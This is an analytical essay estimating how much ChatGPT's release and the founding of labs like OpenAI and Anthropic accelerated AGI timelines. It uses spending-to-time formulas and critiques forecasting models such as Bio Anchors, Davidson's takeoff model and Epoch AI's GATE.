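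Their guesses about ChatGPT's release are easier to compare, because both men started from the same figure of $10 billion. Habryka defended it by noting that ChatGPT had about as many users as other products worth $10 billion and was growing far faster. Christiano doubted that ChatGPT had raised even OpenAI's valuation by that much, since investors also valued GPT-4, the programming model Codex and the image generator DALL-E. But he accepted an increase of 2–5% in Habryka's broad total of $200–500 billion for AI investment in 2023. He guessed that this would bring AGI forward by 1–2 weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He guessed 1–4 weeks for the release as a whole, because he thought it had also sped up AI in other ways.

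Habryka gave the $10 billion more weight. He had long guessed, with great uncertainty, that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AGI only a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. He expected an unusually large part of the ChatGPT money to go towards AGI, so he counted each dollar as 3–5 dollars of ordinary AI investment. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had transformed the race between companies, which raises the average effect. He expected the extra investment to attract further investment.

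### Turning money into time

A simple formula gives a rough check on these guesses. Suppose the compute available for training grows $G$-fold a year, and a release makes developers spend a fraction $x$ more than they otherwise would at every later date. If computing costs the same as before, they always have $1+x$ times as much of it. They are then ahead of the old path by $\Delta$ years, where

$$(1+x)\,C_0G^{t} = C_0G^{t+\Delta}, \quad\text{so}\quad \Delta = \frac{\ln(1+x)}{\ln G}.$$

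With training compute growing fivefold a year, the gains are small unless spending rises a great deal.

| Lasting rise in spending | AGI arrives sooner by |
|---|---|
| 2% | 4–5 days |
| 5% | 11 days |
| 20% | About 6 weeks |
| 100% | About 5 months |

Christiano's increase of 2–5% therefore gives 4–11 days, a little less than the 1–2 weeks he guessed. With threefold growth it gives 7–16 days, almost exactly his range.

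Under Habryka's weighting, $10 billion counts as $30–50 billion of ordinary investment, or 6–25% of his total. The formula converts this into about 2–7 weeks. A result of 8–16 weeks would require ChatGPT to have raised spending permanently by 28–64%. So more than half of Habryka's estimate depends on the small chance of a very large effect and on the further investment he expected. He gave no separate figures for either.

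One objection to Habryka's numbers makes the effect larger. Another participant thought the big companies had spent only about $50 billion. Adding the $100 billion that Habryka assumed for start-ups and other new organisations gives a total AI investment of about $150 billion. If ChatGPT still added $10 billion, it increased the total by 6.7%, and with Habryka's weighting the formula gives 6–9 weeks. But a narrower total leaves out much of the spending that has little to do with AGI, so the weight should probably be lower too.

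The formula also assumes that the rise lasts. Suppose developers spend 5% more on chips for a single year and then return to their old path. If their purchases grow fivefold a year and the chips never wear out, the extra chips put them about nine days ahead at the end of that year. Two years later they are less than half a day ahead, because later purchases are much larger. This supports Christiano's view that one year of extra investment brings timelines forward by less than a week, unless people used the money for something that lasts longer than a lead in chips.

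Even a lasting rise in spending brings timelines forward by less if it pushes up the price of chips. The formula's result is then multiplied by $\eta/(1+\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the elasticity of chip supply. Doubling spending gains about one month if $\eta = 0.25$ and about four months if $\eta = 4$. Algorithmic progress also reduces the gain. If algorithms triple in efficiency every year regardless of spending, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and doubling spending gains three months instead of five.

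The formula does not account for projects that cost little but teach others a lot. In 2023 Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy wanted to pay researchers to measure what language models can do, and expected this to bring superhuman AI closer. She asked 47 senior people who worked on AI risk whether the funding would do more good than harm, but not how many days closer it would bring superhuman AI. She reported the results in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study LLM capabilities* (RFPs are requests for proposals). Of the 30 who answered, 25 were positive or leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative.

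Habryka leaned positive but said he would object if the money paid for a $5 million run that trained frontier models on many game environments. On his lowest estimate of total AI investment, $5 million a year is 0.0025%, which the formula converts into about eight minutes. Even if every dollar counted ten times, the result would be less than an hour and a half. Any worry about such a project must therefore be about what other developers would learn from it.

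### Level or growth rate

The gains are much larger if a release makes spending grow faster. If AGI needs $K$ times today's training compute, and compute grows by a factor of $G$ each year, AGI arrives after $\ln K/\ln G$ years. A thousandfold increase takes 6.3 years at threefold annual growth and 4.3 years at fivefold growth, so the faster rate saves two years. Developers whose spending grows threefold a year would need a one-time increase of about ninefold to save as much time.

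The time saved by faster growth also depends on how far away AGI is, as the table shows, while the time saved by a one-time increase does not.

| Increase in compute still needed | Spending doubles once, and compute still grows threefold a year | Growth rises from threefold to fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 7.6 months sooner | 8 months sooner |
| 1,000-fold | 7.6 months sooner | 2 years sooner |
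| 1,000,000-fold | 7.6 months sooner | 4 years sooner |

Small changes in growth also add up. When compute grows fivefold a year, a 5% increase in the level of spending brings a given amount of compute forward by 11 days. If the yearly growth factor instead rises by 5%, from 5 to 5.25, a thousandfold increase arrives more than six weeks sooner. Spending is then about 5% higher after one year and 10% higher after two, and the gap keeps growing.

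Much of the disagreement about ChatGPT is about which of these changes it caused. Christiano's estimate of 1–2 weeks fits a one-time increase, though he said it depended on how fast investment was already growing and how much of that growth would have happened anyway. Karnofsky's critic thought each new product feature sped up the whole field and pushed competitors to find the next one, which would raise the growth rate for as long as the competition lasted.

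A few years of faster growth have the same final effect as a one-time increase. In Epoch AI's data, for example, the computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year after that. If it would have grown 2.5-fold in 2023 without the boom, the boom made it 2.4 times as high as it would otherwise have been. At the later growth rate, that is a lead of about 11 months. ChatGPT was only one cause of this lead, but the lead would be longer if growth after 2023 would also have been slower without the boom.

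Forecasters face the same choice between growth patterns when they extrapolate from the boom. One used Nvidia's revenue to estimate when AI could do all remote work. Assuming constant percentage growth gave 7–8 years. But since early 2023 quarterly revenue had grown in a straight line, by about $5 billion each quarter, and extending that line gave centuries. The forecaster considered centuries far too pessimistic but took the straight line as a reason to expect more than eight years. Growth has since picked up. The straight line implies that quarterly revenue would rise by about $20 billion in a year, but it rose by about $50 billion in the year to July 2026, to $96.2 billion, according to the figures in Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026).

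### Months from one more competitor

In mid-2023 Karnofsky's critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had shortened AI timelines by 3–5 months over the previous nine months. He also thought it had led companies to release two significant product features that they would not otherwise have released. He based the estimate mainly on his belief that OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because of Anthropic, and he expected the effect to grow as AI began to improve itself.

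Karnofsky called it a "big leap" to assume that if a product arrives some months early, transformative AI will arrive early by the same number of months. He thought that if companies had released particular products at different times, the dates of other technological breakthroughs would have shifted by much less. He also pointed out that with a later release, policymakers would have started paying attention to AI later, which offsets some of the gain from delay for anyone who hopes regulation will slow AI down. He did not give a number of his own.

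The critic's figure of 3–5 months looks high next to the others. By the formula, it requires a lasting 50–96% rise in spending. It is also higher than Habryka's 8–16 weeks, although Habryka was estimating the effect of releasing ChatGPT at all, while the critic was mostly estimating the effect of releasing ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. Both estimates include the investment that followed ChatGPT, so adding them would count some of it twice.

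A later assessment, written after DeepSeek published its reasoning model, gives no figure but expects Anthropic's current work to have a smaller effect. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* answers "at least a little", mainly because a strong competitor pushes OpenAI to release models with less testing. Anthropic does not seem to have revealed much about reasoning models before OpenAI and DeepSeek did. The assessment also holds that Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic probably did shorten timelines significantly. It adds that by openly racing to automate AI research, Anthropic might draw in more companies and countries and make them more hostile to one another. Estimates in days don't measure this harm, which could occur even if AGI arrives on the same date.

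### Years from the bet on scaling

The guess of 3–7 years comes from a LessWrong commenter who imagined that OpenAI had neither scaled GPT-2 up into GPT-3 nor invested in RLHF. He thought few other organisations could have tried either, and even fewer would have done so soon. He was not confident in the figure, which he called "just my eyeballing", and asked for better-informed estimates.

Another participant in the same discussion thought that Google and others were only about six months from releasing chatbots. That is compatible with the commenter's view, because Google's position in late 2022 depended heavily on GPT-3. Cottier's estimate conflicts with it, since he expected that without OpenAI's papers, others would have reached the same point about six months later. The commenter also included the time needed to turn such a model into something like ChatGPT, but that alone cannot explain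 a gap of several years.

The commenter's figure is for ChatGPT's abilities, and he used two deliberately extreme models to consider what it implies for AGI. In the first, AGI arrives as soon as computing is cheap enough, so OpenAI doesn't change the date and only shows people earlier what is coming. In the second, AGI requires a series of discoveries, and OpenAI brings it forward by making some of them early. He thought the real world was closer to the second model. He also guessed that language models come a fairly predictable time before AGI, because they are useful enough to drive its development. If so, AGI would also arrive the full 3–7 years earlier.

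Cheaper compute would shorten the delay somewhat. Suppose developers start $d$ years later and then raise their spending just as they actually did, while each dollar buys 40% more compute every year. They would start with $1.4^d$ times as much compute per dollar, which makes up for $d\,\ln 1.4/\ln 5 \approx 0.21d$ years if compute grows fivefold a year. A delay of 3–7 years to ChatGPT would then delay AGI by about 2.4–5.5 years. The delay would be longer if chips improved more slowly without demand from AI.

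In 2025 a critic of Anthropic similarly argued that OpenAI's existence had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Much of his evidence comes from the journalist Karen Hao. After GPT-3, Google's research chief Jeff Dean urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model, but executives did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that nobody in China would have got $1 billion for such an expensive technology without a clear account of its uses. Geoffrey Irving brought DeepMind a memo from OpenAI that argued for scaling language models, so OpenAI contributed even to DeepMind's early start.

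Hao also describes a demonstration that helped OpenAI pay for GPT-3. Microsoft was considering its first investment in 2019, and Bill Gates was the last person there who needed convincing. OpenAI's robot hand and game-playing systems did not impress him, because he wanted a model that could read books and answer questions about them. In April a few researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2 in Seattle, which won him over just enough for the deal to go through. Microsoft's $1 billion came with a supercomputer of 10,000 Nvidia chips, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3. If OpenAI had not scaled up GPT-2, it might have had neither the money nor the computer to train GPT-3.

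The critic understates how much other companies did before ChatGPT. Google had already trained PaLM, which was much larger than GPT-3. But Google built PaLM after seeing GPT-3, so PaLM is weak evidence of what Google would have done if OpenAI had never existed.

### A world without the leading laboratories

Members of the AI safety community helped to inspire or fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and in 2023 a group on LessWrong argued about how much this had sped up AGI. One participant thought that even if it had given the field a ten-year head start, AGI would arrive less than four years sooner. He argued that without the community's help, sales of video games would still have paid for better graphics chips, and somebody would eventually have persuaded investors to try larger models. He thought progress would then have been extremely fast because so much hardware would have been available.

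By the calculation above, cheaper computing reduces a ten-year delay only to about eight years. The delay would fall below four years only if investors increased spending faster than they did in reality, or if researchers found many of the necessary algorithms before the boom. Both are possible, but the participant did not estimate either.

Another participant estimated the speed-up at about five years, and a third had thought people meant 10–40 years. One participant who considered the community's influence large gave only about a 3% chance that the speed-up exceeded a decade, because computing would by then be cheap enough for somebody to try today's methods. Someone else listed prominent researchers who would have worked on AI anyway, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Ilya Sutskever and Demis Hassabis.

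In 2025 David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, wrote a fictional history of a world in which nobody takes AGI seriously and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. Cloud companies sell language models as dull office infrastructure, so for years nobody tries to make them much larger. The largest models use about as much compute as GPT-3.5 in 2025 and reach the size of GPT-4 in 2026, both about three years later than in reality. The companies then notice that scaling works, and by 2028 they have mostly caught up with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Manheim wrote the story to challenge the assumption that a world without these laboratories would have had more time to make AI safe, but he says it is not evidence.

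The fast ending depends partly on an unrelated change to history. In the story, ASML licenses its most advanced chip-making technology to several other companies during the pandemic, so chips are plentiful when the boom begins. A model like GPT-4 costs a few million dollars in 2026. If each dollar had bought 40% more computing every year since 2022, GPT-4's estimated $79 million cost would have fallen only to about $20 million. Without the ASML deals, the companies in the story would have caught up more slowly.

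One reader guessed that a world without Yudkowsky and Bostrom would have been only 6–12 months behind by 2025, because thinking machines were already a standard subject in philosophy classes and science fiction, and other people would have introduced founders to investors. Manheim replied that people too easily treat technology as predetermined, and pointed out that the world largely abandoned solar power during the 1970s and 1980s. But in his own story, companies find profitable uses for language models within a few years, which makes such long neglect unlikely.

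## Why compute-centric models handle these effects poorly

In principle, a modeller could replace the guesses about ChatGPT with a calculation by running a forecasting model with and without the release and comparing the dates. In a compute-centric model, the release can affect the dates only if it changes how much developers spend, how much computing they get for their money or how good their algorithms are. The modeller has to know which of these numbers to change and by how much, and the main models offer little help with either.

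### Spending on a fixed schedule

Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report of 2020 was the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and calculated when developers would be able to afford it. The effective compute of the largest training run is

$$E(t) = S(t) \times H(t) \times A(t),$$

where $S$ is spending on the run, $H$ is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, and $A$ is the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra set the path of each in advance. Spending starts at about $1 billion in 2025 and doubles roughly every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. After that it grows only as fast as GDP.

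No number in Bio Anchors depends on whether OpenAI released ChatGPT. To model a world without the release, a user could lower the starting amount of spending, slow its doubling or begin the schedule later, but would have to decide the size of the change from other evidence. The result also depends on what else would have been delayed. Tom Davidson, who later extended Cotra's work, says in his slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* that effective compute in the largest training runs grew by about one order of magnitude a year over the previous decade. Higher spending contributed 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, better algorithms 0.4 and cheaper computing 0.1. The table applies those rates to a three-month delay.

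| What happens three months later | Delay to advanced AI |
|---|---|
| Spending only | 1.5 months |
| Spending and better algorithms | 2.7 months |
| Spending, better algorithms and cheaper computing | 3 months |
| Spending only, but it reaches its limit before advanced AI arrives | None |

The last row applies to Cotra's central forecast. On her schedule, spending reaches its limit of 1% of GDP in the early 2040s, about a decade before her median date for transformative AI. A boom that started a few months earlier would have brought some intermediate systems forward, but spending would have stopped at the same limit and the median date would not have moved. Bio Anchors therefore assumes complete give-back for any early spending if AI arrives after spending reaches the limit. Cotra chose the limit as a plausible maximum for one project, not as a finding about how investors react.

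### A growth rate that changes once

Davidson's model, published in 2023, adds the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. He used it to estimate how long it would take to go from AI that can do 20% of economic tasks to AI that can do all of them. His best guess was that this transition requires 10,000 times as much effective compute, and in the median simulation it took three years, according to Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy.

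Davidson uses two growth rates for the share of world output spent on AI chips, one before "wake-up" and one after. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* defines wake-up as the point when people recognise AI's economic potential and start investing more. In the model, this happens when AI becomes able to automate enough work. ChatGPT's release therefore doesn't affect the date of wake-up, even though it seems to fit the definition, because the underlying language model already existed and the release did not change what AI could automate.

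A user can instead move wake-up by hand. Suppose spending grows by $s_0$ orders of magnitude a year before wake-up and $s_1$ after it, while cheaper chips and better algorithms together add $r$. If wake-up comes $w$ years earlier, advanced AI arrives earlier by

$$\Delta = w\,\frac{s_1 - s_0}{s_1 + r}.$$

With invented values of $s_0 = 0.3$, $s_1 = 0.5$ and $r = 0.5$, waking up three months earlier brings AI forward by 18 days. This result depends mostly on the difference between the two growth rates, which nobody has measured. Davidson expected spending to grow faster when important companies and governments woke up, and more slowly when they ran into limits on budgets and chips. In his slides, spending grows by about 0.3 orders of magnitude a year during takeoff, compared with 0.5 in the previous decade.

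Davidson considered the lack of any modelling of companies' incentives to invest a significant weakness of his work. His best guess for wake-up was around 2034, which by early 2023 already looked late to readers who had watched the reaction to ChatGPT. It was also unclear whether wake-up had already happened, because investment was rising quickly but remained far from the wartime scale that Davidson used as a comparison. The model treats wake-up as a single switch between two growth rates, so it cannot represent a gradual one.

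*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* uses Davidson's model to study extra investment. It raises the growth rate of spending by the same amount before and after wake-up and keeps the two rates equal, which removes wake-up from the calculation. Faster growth in spending led to a faster takeoff, as the author had expected from a simpler model of his own. In that model, higher spending lets AI reach the takeoff threshold with less algorithmic progress, which leaves more algorithmic improvements to be found. But investing early made no difference to takeoff speed if spending would have reached its maximum before takeoff anyway.

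A reply pointed out that the simpler model treats the possible increase in spending as fixed. The room for an increase is really the gap between the chips used in the largest training run and all the AI chips in the world. That gap had been doubling every couple of years, and developers who increase spending quickly give it less time to grow. Both the post and the reply assume a given rise in investment, so an estimate of how much a single release would add has to come from another source.

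### An investor who already knows

Epoch AI's model *GATE* (2025) is the only one of these models in which investment is a decision. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment in chips, research on hardware, research on algorithms, and ordinary capital such as buildings. The planner chooses the division that maximises

$$W = \int_0^\infty L(t)\,u(c(t))\,e^{-\beta t}\,dt, \quad\text{with}\quad u(c) = \frac{c^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta},$$

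where $L$ is the population, $c$ is consumption per person, $u$ is the benefit that a person gets from it, $\beta$ measures impatience, and $\eta$ determines how quickly additional consumption loses its value. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of human tasks. This raises output, part of which the planner invests in more compute.

*GATE* treats supply limits more carefully than the earlier models. Chips wear out or become obsolete at about 30% a year, and buying them quickly costs more. If the planner adds chips at a yearly rate equal to a share $x$ of the existing stock, the cost per chip rises by a factor of

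$$\frac{(1+ax)^{\chi}-1}{\chi a x},$$

where $a$ and $\chi$ determine how severe the bottlenecks are. With $a = 1$ and $\chi = 3$, adding chips at 100% of the stock a year makes each one cost 2.3 times the normal price, and at 200% a year each costs 4.3 times the normal price.

Even with these costs, the planner invests far more than anyone actually does. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the optimal investment in AI for 2025 at $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion announced for Stargate. The optimum is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would be worth a large part of that. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* reports that investment in compute could exceed 10% of world GDP, also about 50 times the actual level.

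The planner in the basic version of *GATE* knows from the start how much compute each degree of automation requires, so a demonstration like ChatGPT cannot surprise it or affect its decision to invest. ChatGPT could influence the model only through the starting values. Epoch AI sets the share of tasks that AI can already do so that the planner's spending on compute matches the real figure. If ChatGPT had never come out and less excited investors had spent less, this procedure would have produced a lower starting share of automated tasks, as if AI were less capable.

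An optional addition makes the planner uncertain about how compute relates to automation. The planner considers several possible relationships, which agree at first but level off at different points. As developers train larger models, the planner rules out every relationship under which AI would have stopped improving by then. This raises the probability of full automation, and investment rises with it. For example, if the planner initially gives a 50% chance to full automation, 25% to a halt when AI can do 30% of tasks, and 25% to a halt at 60%, the chance of full automation rises to $0.5/0.75$, or 67%, once AI passes 30%, and to 100% once it passes 60%.

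This is the closest any of these models comes to the effect of a demonstration, but the planner learns too early. In the model, everyone learns what an AI system can do when a developer trains it. In 2022, investors and the public learned what GPT-3.5 could do most of a year after OpenAI did. A release that only shows people an existing AI system gives the planner no new information, so ChatGPT's release would still have no effect in the model. To include that effect, the model would need insiders and outsiders with different beliefs.

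### Given paths for compute, and a revenue anchor

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, looks more closely at how AI takes over AI research. Its December 2025 model takes projections of a leading company's compute and workforce as inputs and calculates how quickly software improves as AI does more of the coding and helps choose which experiments to run. To model a world without ChatGPT, a user has to supply lower projections, much as with Bio Anchors, but this model then calculates how much slower research would be.

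The project's forecasts also use time horizons, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that AI can complete with a given reliability. The project's members guessed that AI would begin to improve itself in earnest at a horizon between a few weeks and a few months. A forecaster who extends the trend in time horizons to that point doesn't model spending separately. The trend combines the effects of everything developers bought, discovered and borrowed from each other, so the forecaster can't tell from it how much of the progress is due to ChatGPT.

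In August 2026 the project added a revenue anchor. Revenue is a more promising starting point for this question, because it responds to releases and pays for later models. But it can mislead someone estimating what would have happened without a particular product. Suppose a forecaster expects advanced AI when revenue reaches a certain level, and sales would have started three months later without ChatGPT. The revenue curve and the forecast then both move three months later, even if developers would have used investors' money to train the same models on the same dates. Extrapolating revenue assumes that sales and capability move together, but they don't when a release is delayed.

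### Counting the same money twice

The historical growth of compute already includes reactions to demonstrations. Developers increased their training runs in the 2010s partly because of earlier successes such as AlphaGo, and trends that extend past 2022 also include the response to ChatGPT. Adding an estimate of how much demonstrations speed up this growth would therefore count some of these reactions twice.

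Suppose demonstrations caused 0.1 of the 0.5 orders of magnitude that spending added each year. If advanced AI needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, and all inputs together increase effective compute by one order of magnitude a year, it arrives in four years. That forecast already includes the effect of demonstrations, so adding the 0.1 again would count it twice and wrongly shorten the forecast to 3.6 years. Subtracting the 0.1 shows that advanced AI would take 4.4 years without demonstrations, so they bring it forward by about five months.

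The subtraction is difficult because the trend data don't separate induced spending from independent spending. The years used to fit the trend also matter. A trend that ends in 2021 includes no reaction to ChatGPT, but it does include the average reaction to earlier demonstrations. Extending it therefore means assuming that similar demonstrations will keep coming. A modeller could still add an estimate of ChatGPT's effect to such a forecast, but only the part that exceeds this average reaction.

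### One history and no control group

The effect of ChatGPT's release is hard to measure because, unlike a drug trial, it has no comparison group. Almost every AI developer, investor and chip maker heard about ChatGPT in the same weeks. Italy blocked it for a month and OpenAI never offered it in China, but people in both countries could read the news, and Chinese developers responded too.

Comparing dates does not help much either. GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT, while Nvidia was starting to sell a much better chip and investors were adjusting to higher interest rates. Companies report spending by the quarter, and the two releases fall in consecutive quarters. Any jump in orders after March 2023 could be a delayed response to ChatGPT or a prompt response to GPT-4.

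Statisticians could average out these coincidences if there were more demonstrations. Perhaps three or four have been large enough to matter, including GPT-3, ChatGPT and DeepSeek's R1, and they differed in kind. Specialists learned from GPT-3, the public learned from ChatGPT, and R1 made investors doubt that AI needed so many chips. A model with separate parameters for beliefs, revenue, rivalry and delays would have more unknowns than there are events to estimate them from.

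Old forecasts can't replace the missing control group, because they don't describe a world without ChatGPT. Cotra made her forecast in 2020 without knowing about ChatGPT, but a sensible forecast of AI spending at that time already allowed for the chance that some product would become popular. If actual spending matches the forecast, ChatGPT may have had no effect on spending, or it may have been the popular product that the forecaster was expecting.

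### Many companies, one total

Bio Anchors models the largest training run and *GATE* models the whole world's compute, so neither includes companies that react to each other. Epoch AI acknowledges that *GATE*'s planner cannot show how competition affects investment, or why a company might hold back a model or release it early. These decisions matter most in the case of ChatGPT, which began with a company's choice about when to release it.

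Total spending can also be a poor guide to the size of the largest training run. One forecaster guessed that if investors lost their enthusiasm for AI, progress would slow by only a year or two. Google could hire its failed rivals' researchers, buy their data centres cheaply and put everything into one programme. World spending would then fall sharply, while the largest training run might hardly shrink. In a boom, a dozen new companies can buy chips to train similar models, so that total spending rises much faster than the compute available to any one of them.

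Epoch AI's model includes an adjustment for a related problem, which is that companies capture only part of the value of their research because others copy it. Users can make the planner underestimate the return on research, which reduces investment, and the planner never learns that its estimate is wrong. The adjustment can't increase investment, but fear of being overtaken can make a company invest more than the expected profits would justify. The model leaves out this effect because its planner has no competitors.

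### Algorithms depend on the same money

Bio Anchors assumes that algorithms improve at the same speed whether or not investors are enthusiastic. But a company that raises more money hires more researchers and gives them more chips for experiments. A modeller who lowers spending but leaves algorithmic progress unchanged will therefore underestimate the effect of a release, as the difference between the first two rows of the table above suggests.

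Epoch AI does connect the two. In *GATE*, the efficiency of algorithms $S$ grows according to

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = \theta\, S^{-\phi}\, I^{\lambda},$$

where $I$ is spending on research into algorithms, $\theta$ is a constant, and $\lambda$ determines how much extra money helps. If $\phi$ is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Leaving aside the physical limits that Epoch AI adds, this can be rearranged into

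$$S(t)^{\phi} = S(0)^{\phi} + \phi\theta\int_0^t I(u)^{\lambda}\,du.$$

The quality of algorithms then depends on all the research people have ever done. This affects give-back, because a short burst of extra research adds only a fixed amount to a growing total. If the total doubles every year, a burst that makes it 10% larger today makes it 5% larger after one year and just over 1% larger after three. The lead shrinks even though no knowledge is lost. A lasting rise in research spending maintains the lead, as does a lasting rise in chip purchases.

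The numbers in this equation are very uncertain, and it leaves out an important effect of GPT-3's release in 2020. Rivals learned from GPT-3 which line of research to pursue, so they got more for the money they already had. In the equation, this would be a change in $\theta$, the productivity of research, which Epoch AI treats as constant.

### What trends may absorb

A modeller can reply that none of this matters much for forecasting. To estimate when AI would arrive, Cotra and Davidson needed to know how fast compute would grow, whatever the causes. If one product had flopped, another might have impressed investors a few months later, and a ten-year trend would look almost the same.

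Their record on spending supports this. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander reviewed the forecasts using John Crox's evaluation, which drew on Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had been close to right about the growth of spending and the fall in the price of computing, but they had badly underestimated progress in algorithms. They expected algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the actual figure was about three times. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, the date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

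If ChatGPT brought timelines forward by a few weeks, the effect would be too small to detect next to an error of 13 years. Alexander sees only two clear bends in the trends, and neither coincides with ChatGPT's release. The first was in the size of training runs around 2010, and the second was in time horizons around 2024, when developers began letting models reason for longer before answering.

The argument defends the forecasts convincingly but is little evidence of how large ChatGPT's effect was. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the whole trend is delayed by three months, average growth over five years is 4.6-fold a year. A forecast of either rate would count as close in either case. Growth might also have slowed without the release, since developers needed much more money each year just to maintain the same rate.

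The boom may also have caused some of the unexpected progress in algorithms, but Alexander gives a simpler explanation. Cotra relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, and she assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Progress on that old task turned out to be a poor guide to progress at the frontier, where there was more left to discover. This would account for a large error even without the boom.

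Adding investor psychology to such a model could make its forecasts worse. Cotra's forecast shows how much one badly estimated number can distort the result, and each reaction added to the model would require several more estimates. She had said that algorithmic progress was the part she had studied least. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research criticised her model for using single fixed values for important quantities instead of ranges that change over time. The same criticism would apply to any single figure for how strongly investors react.

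Some critics suspect that forecasters adjust their assumptions, perhaps without noticing, until the result matches the prevailing mood. Alexander found this less plausible after looking into Bio Anchors, because only one relevant study existed when Cotra chose her estimate of algorithmic progress. If the critics are right about other models, ChatGPT would have shortened forecasts directly, and comparing forecasts from before and after its release would partly measure how impressed the forecasters were.

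### What a better model would need

A model that could answer the question about ChatGPT would have to distinguish between what AI can do and what people have seen it do. Let $B$ stand for investors' beliefs, which follow the best system on public display. Each developer $i$ orders computing according to

$$O_i = r_iR_i + b_iB + m_i\bar O_{-i},$$

where $R_i$ is its revenue, $\bar O_{-i}$ is the average order of its rivals, and $r_i$, $b_i$ and $m_i$ are the strengths of the three influences. The computers arrive months or years later, and only as fast as factories can make them. Developers use them for training, for research and for serving customers, which leads to new systems and new revenue.

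In such a model, removing ChatGPT changes only the date on which the public first sees a good chatbot. Beliefs and revenue stay lower until GPT-4 or a rival's product comes out. Orders fall by an amount that depends on $r$, $b$ and $m$, and the effect on later systems follows from the delays. The model behaves like Karnofsky's capability model if beliefs catch up at once when GPT-4 appears, and like his calendar-time model if they rise only with time.

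If all developers are alike and each matches a fraction $m$ of its rivals' increases in orders, their reactions to each other multiply the original increase by $1/(1-m)$. Research by Bloom and colleagues on ordinary companies suggests an $m$ of around 0.05, which would add only about 5%. If AI developers matched half of every increase by their rivals, the original increase would double. Nobody has estimated $m$ for AI, and companies' internal plans would be much better evidence than their total spending.

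Parts of such a model already exist. *GATE* includes changing beliefs and rising costs, and recent theoretical work on AI races includes competing developers. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extends current trends to training runs with 1,000 times today's compute and names a change in investor sentiment as one of the most credible reasons growth might depart from those trends. However, it treats sentiment as an outside influence on the forecast rather than as a result of new AI systems.

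Economists have also inferred companies' expectations from how much they invest. One such calculation, which assumes that the latest investments will just break even, implies that productivity will soon rise about 2.7-fold. The forecasting models have no such measure of beliefs. But if companies invest partly because they fear their rivals, this method will overestimate how optimistic they are.

### Studies of slower compute growth

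Researchers have made more progress on the last step, estimating how far a slowdown in compute would delay AI. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress. Compute and time horizons have both grown at steady rates since 2019, so they conclude that the two growth rates should stay in proportion. Using OpenAI's projections of slower compute growth, they find that AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than if the past trend simply continued.

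Under the proportional rule, slower growth in compute means proportionally slower growth in time horizons. If growth in compute fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, time horizons that had been doubling every four months would take seven months to double. The rule is based on a period when both grew at nearly constant rates, so there is little evidence of what happens when one of those rates changes. It also excludes the possibility that AI begins to improve its own algorithms without more chips, which the AI Futures Project expects.

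According to a calculation discussed on LessWrong that covers only compute, the largest training runs were growing about 3.55-fold a year. If funding stopped rising, growth would fall to the 1.4-fold a year that comes from cheaper computing, and a 2,000-fold increase would take more than 22 years instead of six.

Another participant started instead from the supply of chips. He multiplied improvements in chip efficiency, growth in chip production and growth in the share of chips used for one training run, and got a similar figure for the boom but a milder slowdown. The slowdown was milder partly because chip designers may have to accept lower profits and cut their prices when demand weakens, so each dollar buys more. The two agreed that growth of about 1.55-fold a year was plausible for 2028 to 2045. A third participant doubted that growth would be even that fast, because chips improve only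 if companies keep spending more on chip research, and their research budgets would stop growing when their sales did.

Such a slowdown would make the timing of the boom more important. If a release keeps compute growing 3.55-fold a year for three months longer before growth falls to 1.55-fold, developers end up with about 23% more compute than they otherwise would. Gaining that much at the slower rate would take almost six months. This applies only if the release extends the boom. If it just makes the boom start and end three months earlier, developers reach each level of compute three months sooner, both during the boom and afterwards.
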